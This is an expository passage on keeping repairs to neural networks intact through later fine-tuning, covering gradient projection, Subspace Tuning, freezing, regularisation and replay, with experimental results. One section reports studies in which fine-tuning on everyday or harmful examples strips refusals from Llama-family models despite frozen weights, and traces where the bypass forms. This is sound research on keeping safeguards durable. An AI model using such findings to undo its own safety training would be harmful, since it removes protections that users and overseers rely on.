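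*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) applied this idea to deep image classifiers. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) describes a version that uses gradients. After each task, the method collects the task's gradients and removes the part along directions it has already stored. It then applies singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by size. The method adds the fewest directions needed for the stored set to account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. Later updates can't have any component along the stored directions. AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts, uses a similar projection.

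The remaining 5% is unprotected, and a rare behaviour may depend on it. Averaging causes the same problem in EWC, and in both cases it helps to collect gradients from the repaired cases separately. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) describes two further problems. Each task leaves fewer directions for the next one, and the method works poorly or fails when different tasks have very similar inputs. If the new task in the two-weight network also has the input (1, 1) but a different target, its whole gradient lies along the protected direction, so the projection removes it and the network learns nothing. That is useful if the new data contradicts the repair, but similar inputs can also block harmless learning.

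### Protecting the main directions of the weights

People who fine-tune a language model rarely have the data it learned its existing skills from. Subspace Tuning, introduced in *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen et al., 2026), therefore takes the directions it protects from the model's weights.

Singular value decomposition describes a weight matrix as a set of paired input and output directions. For each pair, the matrix measures how much of the incoming signal points along the input direction, multiplies that by a strength, and sends the result along the output direction. Subspace Tuning protects the strongest 99% of these pairs. If U and V contain the protected output and input directions, it replaces a proposed update ΔW with

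(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a signal unchanged. The right-hand bracket stops the update from responding to protected input directions, and the left-hand one stops it from adding to protected output directions. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, only ten directions remain free on each side. At any moment, training can therefore adjust 10 × 10 = 100 independent quantities instead of a million, although matrices that aren't square keep more freedom.

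As with gradient masks, the optimiser can push weights in forbidden directions even when the gradient stays within the permitted ones. This happens because Adam, which AdamW is based on, rescales each weight's update separately. Chavan and colleagues showed the effect by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, on eight short sentences. When they projected the gradient before Adam used it, 69% of the final change still fell outside the permitted directions. When they projected Adam's finished update, none did. The loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.72 when they projected the gradient and 0.13 when they projected the update, compared with 13.0 in unrestricted training.

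Their main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a later Alibaba model, separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. They measured prior capability as the average score on five tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic, coding and following instructions. The table shows results averaged over the four subjects. Sculpting and OPLoRA are earlier methods that also protect the main directions of the weights. They ran each with its published settings.

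| Training method | Accuracy on the new subject | Prior capability |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| Sculpting | 77.9 | 54.9 |
| OPLoRA | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| Subspace Tuning | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Subspace Tuning, directions recalculated every ten steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

Subspace Tuning kept nearly all of the model's prior capability and learned as much on average as ordinary fine-tuning. With fixed directions, however, all of the average gain came from science and finance, while accuracy fell slightly below the original model's in pathology (77.3 compared with 78.3) and medicine (72.4 compared with 74.8). Recalculating the protected directions during training produced gains in all four subjects but reduced prior capability to about 72 in pathology and 71 in medicine. Subspace Tuning therefore reduces the trade-off between stability and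 plasticity compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but doesn't eliminate it.

The results also vary by model. After five passes through the science data with Subspace Tuning, Qwen3-14B lost 0.9 points of prior capability and Qwen3-1.7B lost 8.0. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the team had lowered the protected share to 90% so that the model could learn the task, Subspace Tuning preserved prior capability no better than ordinary fine-tuning when the new subject was science. The team didn't tune the learning rate separately for each method, so ordinary fine-tuning with a better learning rate might have caused less forgetting than the table shows.

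Chavan and colleagues tested whether a newly trained skill, rather than a repaired fault, survives further training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on finance and then on science. With self-distillation, which trains a model on its own rewrites of the examples, the finance score fell 20 points during the science stage. With Subspace Tuning, it didn't fall when the directions were recalculated every ten steps.

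A narrow knowledge edit might do less well. Subspace Tuning ranks directions by their strength in the weight matrix, which may have little to do with their importance to a repair. A small correction that relies on the weakest 1% of directions would be where the method allows new training to make changes. Before training starts, a developer could check for this by measuring how much of the repair falls within the protected directions.

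### Slowing the output embeddings

Subspace Tuning leaves some weights unrestricted, including the embeddings. Han and colleagues froze the output embeddings of word fragments that rarely appear in the new data, and also developed a gentler remedy that changes one optimiser setting.

Those embeddings drift because Adam scales up their tiny but steady gradients. Each step is roughly

learning rate × average gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)

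where ε is a small constant, usually 0.00000001. If a weight's gradient is always 0.00000005, the fraction is about 0.83, so this tiny gradient produces nearly a full-sized step. Raising ε to 0.0001 reduces the fraction to about 0.0005. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.01 still takes 99% of its normal step.

Han and colleagues made this change for the output embeddings only and trained eight models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on Korean text. In the seven that trained stably, it reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on older kinds of text, by 39.4% to 67.9%. Average new learning didn't fall in any of them. Most of these averages come from three runs per model, and one result weakened with more runs. Over six runs, Pythia-410M, an open research model, forgot 32.7% less but also learned 7.0% less of the new material. That drop in learning was within the normal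 variation between runs, but in two of the six runs the change prevented little forgetting and the model learned less.

The benefit depends on the new data. When the team fine-tuned three models on Korean instructions, the change removed 29.8% to 43.3% of the forgetting. With English instructions, which contain few unfamiliar fragments, it removed only 5.6% to 14.6%, because most of the forgetting came from the models' inner layers. Slowing the inner layers removed more of the forgetting. In one of the two models tested, however, it also reduced new learning by more than the normal variation between runs.

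Developers can estimate the risk before training by counting word fragments. Han and colleagues calculated how much of the old text consists of fragments that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, the share was 33.9% with mathematics as the new data, 55.9% with computer code and 63.2% with Korean. Forgetting increased in the same order in all three models they compared. But the count didn't reliably predict the amount of forgetting across different models. The method is most relevant to repairs whose correct answers contain rare names or technical terms, since those answers depend on the embeddings that drift.

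### Close weights can still behave differently

The simplest penalty keeps all weights close to their old values without estimating which ones matter. Han and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, along with a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities and a lower learning rate. They left out EWC because computing F would have required the original training data.

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in new learning |
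|---|---|---|
| Weak distance penalty | 11.2% | −1.3% |
| Medium distance penalty | 29.3% | −4.4% |
| Strong distance penalty | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| Penalty on changed output probabilities | 96.5% | −95.3% |
| Low learning rate | 98.8% | −53.8% |
| Raised ε for output embeddings | 69.5% | +0.4% |

A distance penalty is inefficient because it restricts harmless and harmful changes equally. In the two-weight network, changing the weights by (0.1, −0.1) leaves the answer to A unchanged, while changing them by (0.1, 0.1), which is the same distance, raises it by 0.2. A tight limit on distance therefore blocks useful learning and can still allow a damaging change.

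The same problem affects safeguards. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that keeping a model's weights close to their safety-trained values did not ensure that its safe behaviour survived further training.

EWC partly answers this objection by weighting distance by its effect on the old task. But F describes the old loss only close to the old weights, and a full training run can move well beyond that region. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied how far such local measurements can be trusted. For each fact a model was supposed to keep, they tracked the margin by which the right answer outscored the best wrong one. They nudged the weights and used the results to predict how the margins would respond to other small changes. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the measured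 changes at 0.974 to 0.998.

Despite this accuracy, all five of Su and Zhang's advance predictions about forgetting over a whole run failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, losing a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one on which they had checked the predictions. They also prove that local measurements cannot fully solve this problem, because two systems can match exactly near the starting point and still have completely different chances of forgetting once training leaves that region. EWC's penalty is there to keep weights with a high F inside the region, but weights with a low F can still move far.

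Su and Zhang found a way to certify, before training, that some facts would survive it. For each fact, they compared how far its margin was from failure with how much its sensitivity to weight changes varied during a trial run. A bound that used both held in all 112 test conditions, while a simpler one that ignored the changing sensitivity failed in 14. The stricter bound certified fewer facts, and the tests covered only 40 to 80 steps of plain gradient descent. With Adam, the measured responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps, so the certificates don't yet apply to most fine-tuning of language models.

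Penalising changes in a model's outputs constrains its behaviour directly instead of using weights as a stand-in, but it only works for inputs that the penalty covers. Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on finance with a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities on the training responses. The prior capability score was 78.0 before training, 23.6 after training without the penalty, and 10.6 with the strongest penalty they tried. Accuracy on the finance task also fell, from 73.4 without the penalty to 66.0 with it. One likely reason the penalty did not protect prior capability is that it compared the two models only on finance examples, so it did not directly limit changes in the model's answers elsewhere.

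## The case that the rest of the network routes around a repair

Freezing and regularisation both protect a repair by restricting how weights can change. The objection to both is that a large network can usually produce the same behaviour in many ways, so further training may bypass the repair.

The strong version of this view is that repairing one part of a network and training the rest always produces a bypass around the repair. A more cautious version is that this happens only when the new data favor a bypass. The experiments fit the cautious version much better, but they also show that data can favor a bypass without anyone intending it.

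### How a bypass forms

Suppose a network with a single input x computes

output = (a + b) · x

with a = 1 and b = 0. At x = 1 it outputs 1, but the correct output is 0. An engineer repairs the fault by setting a to 0 and freezing it, so the network now outputs 0.

Someone then trains the network on data that still give 1 as the target at x = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for b is −(1 − b). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step is

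new b = b + 0.1 × (1 − b)

Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so b equals 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n steps. The faulty output is back to 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.90 after 22, while a is still exactly 0.

Elastic weight consolidation would slow this down, because b affects the output at x = 1 as strongly as a does. If the developer measures importance on the repaired case, F for b is 1. With λ = 1, b settles at 0.5 and half the fault returns, while with λ = 4, b settles at 0.2.

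In a deep network, the alternative route usually runs through several weights in a row. Suppose b is the product of two weights, c × d. If both are exactly zero, neither receives a gradient and the route never opens, as with the linked groups of zero weights that Zilly and colleagues studied. If both start at 0.01, the route opens very slowly at first. The faulty output is still below 0.01 after 22 steps and only 0.17 after 40, but it passes 0.90 at step 59. Anyone who tested the repair at step 22 would have concluded that it was safe, so a short trial run is weak evidence that a repair will last.

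### What the new data reward

The example above assumes data that directly reward the old behaviour. A company might use such data unintentionally if it corrects a fact in a model and later fine-tunes the model on documents that still contain the old version. Training then treats the corrected answer as an error and adjusts every trainable weight that can reduce that error.

Other data provide no information about the fault. Suppose all the new examples have x = 0. The gradient for b is the error multiplied by x, which is zero, so b stays at 0 however long training lasts. Gradient descent changes a weight only when doing so affects the loss on the current examples (or when a separate rule such as weight decay acts on it), so it has no built-in tendency to restore what an engineer removed.

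Training can also disturb a repair by accident. Suppose the new data contain only x = 2 with target 1. The network learns this by raising b to 0.5. The output at x = 1 then rises from 0 to 0.5, so half the fault has returned even though no example included that input. If the target at x = 2 were −1, b would fall to −0.5 and the network would have a new fault instead. The direction of the damage depends on details of the new task unrelated to the repair.

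One formula covers all these cases. Let r be the strength of the old behaviour, which here is the output at x = 1. A small training step changes it by about

change in r ≈ −learning rate × (gradient of the new loss) · (gradient of r)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight, for trainable weights only, and adding the results. For b, the gradient of r is 1. At the start of training, the gradient of the loss is −1 for data that reward the fault, 0 for data that neither reward nor penalize it, and −2 for the accidental case with a target of 1. The first step therefore changes r by 0.1, 0 and 0.2 respectively. In this example, accidental damage starts out faster than deliberate damage because the larger input makes the gradient larger.

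Freezing a weight removes its term from this sum and leaves all the others. In a network with billions of weights, the remaining terms will rarely cancel exactly, so real training data are at best nearly silent. A developer can estimate the sum before training from the new data and the repaired cases, but a small result doesn't guarantee that the repair will survive. In the example with c and d, the first step changes r by only 0.00002, yet the fault returns almost completely within 60 steps. Su and Zhang found the same limitation in language models, where accurate local measurements failed to predict forgetting over a whole run.

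### A deleted concept comes back

The most cited evidence for bypass in language models comes from Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned three small models from 2019 (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in text. In each model, they ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the model on the original task and tracked where the lost ability reappeared.

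The F1 score measures performance from 0 to 1, combining the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. DistilBERT scored 0.937 before pruning and 0.034 after it. Two epochs of retraining, or passes through the data, brought it back to 0.915, and eight epochs to 0.928. In a run with place names scored separately, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and recovered to 0.955. Deleting the neurons for people's names gave a similar pattern.

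The score's recovery is unsurprising, since the retraining rewarded exactly the ability that the pruning had removed. Where the ability recovered is more informative. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22.1%. After retraining, its share was 9.0%, and layer 4 had the largest, up from 13.5% to 20.1%. These figures account for the number of neurons left in each layer. The concept had become relatively stronger in earlier layers, as we would expect if other neurons had taken over.

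The shift was partial. The individual neurons that responded most strongly were still in the last layers, and in GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly through the network. The ranking is also relative, so one layer can rise simply because another has fallen.

Whether this counts as a bypass depends on whether the pruned neurons could recover during retraining. Lo and colleagues describe pruning as multiplying the weights by a mask of zeros and ones, but they don't say whether they kept applying the mask during retraining. If they didn't, any zeroed weight that received a gradient could have been trained again, and this could explain part of the recovery. Their diagrams of the retrained networks show the pruned neurons as inactive, and they attribute the recovery to the remaining neurons. A bypass is therefore the likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

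They also found that the deleted concept tended to reappear in neurons that had already responded to related words. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After retraining, it responded most strongly to "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Bronze". Such a neuron is like a route through c and d that starts well above zero, so it takes less training to open. Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship is loose and that individual neurons vary widely.

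If the pattern is real, a repair that deletes a concept is less likely to last when the network still contains many similar concepts. The evidence on narrower deletions is mixed. When the team deleted the neurons for the United States, Canada and Mexico and then looked for the broader concept of North America, that concept returned less strongly than place names had.

The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Deleting the highest-ranked half of its neurons reduced F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half reduced it from 0.443 to 0.219. Evidently, the highest-ranked neurons were not the ones this model relied on most. After eight epochs of retraining, the model with the targeted deletion scored 0.507, well above its original 0.434. It had trained for only three epochs before pruning, so much of that gain may be ordinary learning that an intact model would also have shown.

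### Units that couldn't grow back

*Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025) examines regrowth in VGG16, a standard image-recognition network that earlier researchers had trained to recognise both faces and objects. In its last convolutional layer, the final layer of image filters, some filters mattered mainly for faces and others mainly for objects. For each task, the team selected the 20% of filters whose removal did the most damage. Switching off the face filters reduced accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%.

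They then retrained the network under two conditions. In one, they switched off the units only at the start, so the units could recover. In the other, they kept the units off throughout, which is equivalent to setting a to 0 and freezing it. Retraining on faces restored accuracy to its original level or higher in both conditions. The network recovered fully even when they kept both the face units and the object units off and retrained it on both tasks.

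The units were permanently off, so regrowth can't explain the recovery, and the network must have found another way to do the task. This is the clearest demonstration that holding a component at zero doesn't prevent a behaviour from returning when the training data reinforce it.

Retraining brought the original units back into use when the network was free to use them. When the team switched off the object units only at the start and removed them again after retraining, object recognition suffered about as much as it had originally. For faces, the return to the original units was stronger when the network had to relearn both tasks together. Further training is therefore likely to partly undo a deletion unless the units are kept off throughout, and keeping them off moves the problem elsewhere in the network.

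Miao and Dobs did not identify which units replaced the face units. To check whether the object units had taken over, they removed those units from the retrained network, and object recognition fell by about the usual amount. They conclude that the network hadn't reused the object units for faces. But the test measured object accuracy, so it shows that these units still supported object recognition and doesn't rule out that they also came to support some face recognition.

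Retraining also reduced accuracy by accident, but only on tasks the team left out. For example, object recognition declined when they retrained the network on faces alone, although nothing in the face data rewarded getting objects wrong.

### Repairing a broken network by another route

The same flexibility can help an engineer who wants to undo damage. One independent researcher tested this on OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, and described the result on an online forum. The model has a "superweight", a single weight in an early layer that the whole network depends on. Setting it to zero raised the model's perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884.3. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and a value of 17.4 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 17 equally likely options. When given the start of a sentence about Tokyo's location, the damaged model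 repeated that the city was in the ocean.

The researcher then froze all the existing weights and added a trainable row of numbers to the row of the weight matrix that had contained the superweight. After 400 steps of training to match the original model's predictions, perplexity had fallen to 25.2. This reversed 92.7% of the increase in loss, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan.

Training spread the correction over many entries of the new row. The row included the position of the missing weight, so the simplest solution throughout was to restore that one number and leave the rest at zero. The learned row had nearly three times the magnitude of the original and pointed in a very different direction (a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model much worse.

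This happens because every weight in the row whose input is active receives a gradient, so all of these weights change at the same time. Gradient descent doesn't search for the smallest or tidiest correction.

This was a single small experiment, and everything it trained fed into the same output as the deleted weight. It shows that a network can recover a lost function without recovering the original weights, but it doesn't show that the function moved to another part of the network. Comparing weights also looks even less useful as a test of whether a deleted behaviour has returned, because a network can regain the behaviour while the deleted weight is still far from its old value.

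### Freezing scattered weights

In all of these experiments, the new training directly rewarded the lost behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has an unrelated purpose, and it is harder to determine whether protected behaviour still disappears when nobody is training against it.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-chat in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They ranked the model's weights by their estimated importance to its refusals of harmful requests, froze the top share, and fine-tuned the rest on a small number of everyday instructions and answers. The frozen weights were scattered throughout the network. The table gives the failure rate, the share of 100 harmful requests that the model did not refuse after fine-tuning.

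| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19.2% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights cut the failure rate by more than half with ten examples, but made almost no difference with a hundred. Freezing nearly half the weights made no difference with a hundred examples. Freezing slowed the loss but didn't stop it, much as the two-step route through c and d looked harmless at first and then opened.

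Wei and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the protected weights. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) support this in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, where transplanting the changes in unfrozen weights into the original model was enough to reproduce much of the failure. They also found that these weights didn't overlap with the frozen ones, but this is weaker evidence because frozen weights can't change.

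Neither experiment distinguishes a bypass of the frozen weights from drift in their inputs. Trainable weights came before the frozen ones in almost every part of the network, so the frozen weights may have been receiving different signals. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that a transformer's layers share a stream of signals, through which changes elsewhere can still reach a frozen neuron.

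Ordinary overwriting could also explain some of the lost refusals. Wei and colleagues' ranking of weights by importance is an estimate, and it may have missed some that refusals depend on and so left them unfrozen. Even with 67.3% of the model frozen, about two billion weights were free to change.

### Why whole blocks held where scattered weights did not

The main reply to Wei and colleagues is that they froze the wrong kind of part. Li and colleagues, whose safety-layers experiment showed that freezing a block of middle layers preserved most refusals, compared both methods on four models. For each model, they used the same fine-tuning data and froze the same proportion of the network, either as one block or as the scattered neurons that Wei and colleagues' method selected.

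Freezing scattered neurons did almost nothing to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 43.65% of malicious questions with scattered neurons frozen and 44.42% with nothing frozen. Llama-2-7b-chat did slightly worse with scattered neurons frozen, answering 12.69% compared with 10.58% with nothing frozen. The team also fine-tuned the models on two datasets that put more pressure on refusals but contained no harmful material. The models then answered between 41.9% and 81.4% of the malicious questions with scattered neurons frozen, and at most 9.1% with the block frozen.

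This result counts against the strong version of the bypass view. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refusals mostly survived even though 25 of the 32 layers were free to train, which should have left plenty of room for a route around the other seven. When the new data don't reinforce the old behaviour, spare capacity alone isn't enough to produce a bypass.

Li and colleagues think scattered freezing fails because many of the selected neurons handle meaning in general, not safety. Another possible reason is that scattered freezing leaves neurons throughout the network that add a signal from a frozen weight to one from a free weight. Training can cancel the frozen weight's contribution by changing the free weight until the total fits the new data. A frozen block has no free weights inside it, so it always computes the same function of its inputs, and a bypass has to form in the layers before or after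 it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two methods differed both in which weights they selected and in how those weights were arranged.

The two teams also used different examples, prompt formats and training settings. With nothing frozen, the same Llama-2 chat model had a failure rate of 94% after Wei and colleagues trained it on 100 everyday examples, but 10.58% after Li and colleagues trained it on 1,000. Whatever the exact cause, Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning was far more destructive, so the success of block freezing in Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that it would have worked in Wei and colleagues'. The fair comparison is the one Li and colleagues ran within their own set-up, and it favours blocks.

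Block freezing protected Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct less as Li and colleagues added more harmful examples, as it had with Llama-2-7b-chat. When the harmful examples equalled 5%, 10% and 20% of the ordinary ones, the model answered 8.1%, 23.3% and 78.8% of malicious questions with its safety layers frozen, and 59.4%, 90.7% and 98.8% with nothing frozen. The learning rate was 60 times lower than in their other runs on this model, so the protection weakened even with small training steps. They didn't repeat the scattered-neuron comparison on these data.

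Lee and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates a bypass from input drift. They froze every layer from the bottom of the network up to a chosen point, rather than a block in the middle. Nothing before the frozen layers could change, so for a given text these layers received the same input and produced the same output as before training. Refusals still fell almost to zero in all six models they tested this way when the new data contained enough harmful examples and nothing else. Overwriting and input drift can't explain this loss, because the frozen layers' weights and inputs hadn't changed, so the cause had to be in the layers above.

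They confirmed this by locating the damage in the network. They ran the original model and the further-trained model on the same text and copied the original's internal signals at one layer into the trained model for every word or word fragment it generated. If refusals return, the layers above that point can still produce them when given the right signals. If refusals don't return, the damage lies at least partly higher up. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the signals at layer 15 was enough to achieve at least half the possible recovery after training with nothing frozen. When the team froze layers 0 to 17 and trained again, they had to copy the signals at layer 27 or 28 to reach that level, so the change that broke the repair had moved into the layers that were still free.

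Such a bypass may work without building a second copy of the old behaviour. The frozen layers can keep sending the signal that used to trigger a refusal while the later layers learn to respond to it differently, so the refusal behaviour may be suppressed rather than erased.

When the new data were harmful, Lee and colleagues also couldn't distinguish between freezing the blocks that Li and colleagues had identified and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Choosing the right layers had given a large advantage with ordinary data.

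Freezing the lower layers still had some effect. The models rarely refused outright, but in all six, an automatic safety classifier rated fewer answers as unsafe than when nothing was frozen. Freezing the same number of upper layers had almost no such effect. With the lower layers frozen, the share of answers that were neither clear refusals nor unsafe rose from 7% to 30%, and about two-thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning. Further training had bypassed the frozen layers, but the models kept some of their earlier caution.

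## The case for keeping the repaired behaviour in the training data

Replay keeps the repaired behaviour in the training data and, unlike freezing and regularisation, leaves every weight free to change. The argument for it is that people repair a network to change its behaviour, so later training should keep rewarding the corrected answers, whichever weights produce them. If the network bypasses the repaired component and the fault returns, the loss on the repaired cases rises, and training pushes against the bypass.

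In the two-weight example, training on task B alone made the answer to A wrong, and freezing either weight left one of the tasks wrong. Replay, which keeps task A's example in the training data alongside task B's, solves both tasks. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step lowers w1 from 0.5 to 0.25, and the answer to A falls to 0.75. That error raises w2 to 0.625 on the next step, and the weights gradually approach the solution, w1 = 0 and w2 = 1. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reached only a compromise between the tasks. Gradient projection also found the solution, but it needed a record of the direction that task A depends on, while replay needs only the example from task A.

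### Three losses

The simplest version stores old examples and adds their loss to the new one:

loss = new-task loss + λ × loss on old examples

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) write replay this way in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*. A developer who just mixes the two kinds of data, with a share p of old examples, in effect sets λ to p / (1 − p), so 1% replay means a λ of about 0.01.

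In the two-weight network, any λ above zero eventually leads to the same solution, because one setting of the weights satisfies both tasks. The size of λ matters more when the data conflict. In the bypass example, the repair required an output of 0 at x = 1, but the new data gave a target of 1 there. Replaying the repaired case makes the free weight b settle at 1 / (1 + λ), so half the fault returns with λ = 1 and a fifth with λ = 4. EWC gave the same results, so replay has no advantage in this case. The better remedy is to find and remove the contradictory examples.

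If nobody kept the old examples, a saved copy of the repaired model can generate stand-ins. The copy produces prompts x and answers y, and the model in training learns to give the same answers:

loss = new-task loss − λ × average of log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y. The method also passes on any mistakes in the copy's answers.

Distillation trains the model to match all of the saved copy's probabilities instead of one sampled answer:

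loss = new-task loss + λ × average of KL(π_old ‖ π)

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they agree. If the old model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new one gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. On the same prompts, generated replay has the same average gradient as distillation with this divergence, because the two losses differ only by a term that the trained weights don't affect. Distillation gives a less noisy signal, but it requires running a second model throughout training, which Wu and colleagues say doubles the memory needed.

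The saved copy must be made after the repair, because an earlier copy would train the fault back into the network. Replaying the original pretraining text carries the same risk if that text contains the old version of an edited fact.

### How much old data to mix in

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how forgetting falls as the share of pretraining text in the fine-tuning data rises. They trained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on general web text. They then fine-tuned each model on twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and computer code, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens (words or word fragments) of each kind. They set the share of pretraining text at 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%, and tested every combination, for a total of 1,500 runs. They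 measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text at the point where the model did best on unseen text of the new kind.

One formula fits the results:

rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of new tokens and p is the share of old text. The team fitted the other five constants separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with model size, and replaying old text has the same effect as making the model larger. For scientific papers B is 544, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as using a model 6.4 times the size. The formula predicted the final loss on pretraining text with an average error of 0.49%.

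The fitted constants imply these reductions in the part of the forgetting that depends on replay:

| New text | 0.1% old text | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 13% | 38% | 51% | 76% |
| Scientific papers | 27% | 62% | 75% | 92% |
| Mathematics problems | 82% | 94% | 96% | 99% |

Replay helps most when the new text is least like the old. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting, which slightly overstates the benefit for Wikipedia. Their formula includes a constant, E, of about 0.05 that replay doesn't reduce. They attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.68 without replay and 0.22 with 1%. For the largest model, the rises are about 0.11 and 0.07.

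Replaying old data barely reduced new learning, and when new text was scarce it sometimes improved performance on that text by reducing overfitting. Replay also needs little old data. In one run, 1% came to about 600,000 tokens. But when the supply of old text was limited, long runs repeated it so often that the smallest model overfitted to it, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

These results are averages over general web text, and a repair may concern one fact that rarely appears there. The average loss could stay flat even if further training completely erased the repair.

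Wu and colleagues object to using a fixed share of old data, because a model may need more protection at some stages of training than others. They adjust λ according to the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The further the entropy on old examples moves from its original value, the more weight those examples get. In trial runs on Qwen3-0.6B, larger shifts in entropy after 20 steps correlated with lower general-knowledge accuracy after 150 steps (correlation −0.62). Entropy doesn't show whether a particular repair has been lost, though, because a model that is 95% sure of the wrong answer can have the same entropy as one that is 95% sure of the right one.

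### Training on the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on where the new answers come from. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on answers that the model currently produces is called on-policy training.

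Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics, chemistry questions and a task that involves calling software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task. With reinforcement learning, scores on six tests of older abilities barely changed as the model learned. Imitation reached the same accuracy only with substantial forgetting, which was worst in mathematics. The reward depended only on whether an answer was right, and the training included no penalty for moving away from the original model.

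A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 10% of the time and C 30% of the time, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning makes C less likely and leaves A and B in roughly their old proportions, so the model ends up at about 86% A and 14% B. Training the model to imitate a dataset that always uses B takes it to 100% B. Both models always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.36 for the first and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model.

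One test used a small network that had learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, and was then trained further on the digits only. Its divergence from the original network on the digits predicted how much it forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In the language models the R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved did worse in the small network, at 0.34 to 0.58, and weighting each change by EWC's importance score also gave only 0.58. This is further evidence against judging a repair's safety by how far the weights move.

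Imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the team chose correct labels that kept the small network as close as possible to its original answers. Imitating a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning worked about as well as reinforcement learning. The reduction in forgetting therefore comes from which answers the model trains on. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning, so penalising wrong answers wasn't the cause.

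The training answers need to be fairly recent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that answers generated once by the starting model weren't enough, but that regenerating them at every pass through the data could reduce forgetting substantially. This may explain why finance accuracy fell 20 points when Chavan and colleagues trained a model on its own rewrites, if the model wrote them all before training began.

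Forgetting also depends on which model wrote the training answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), imitating answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B. Separately, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible loss of instruction-following in a family of DeepSeek models after reinforcement learning.

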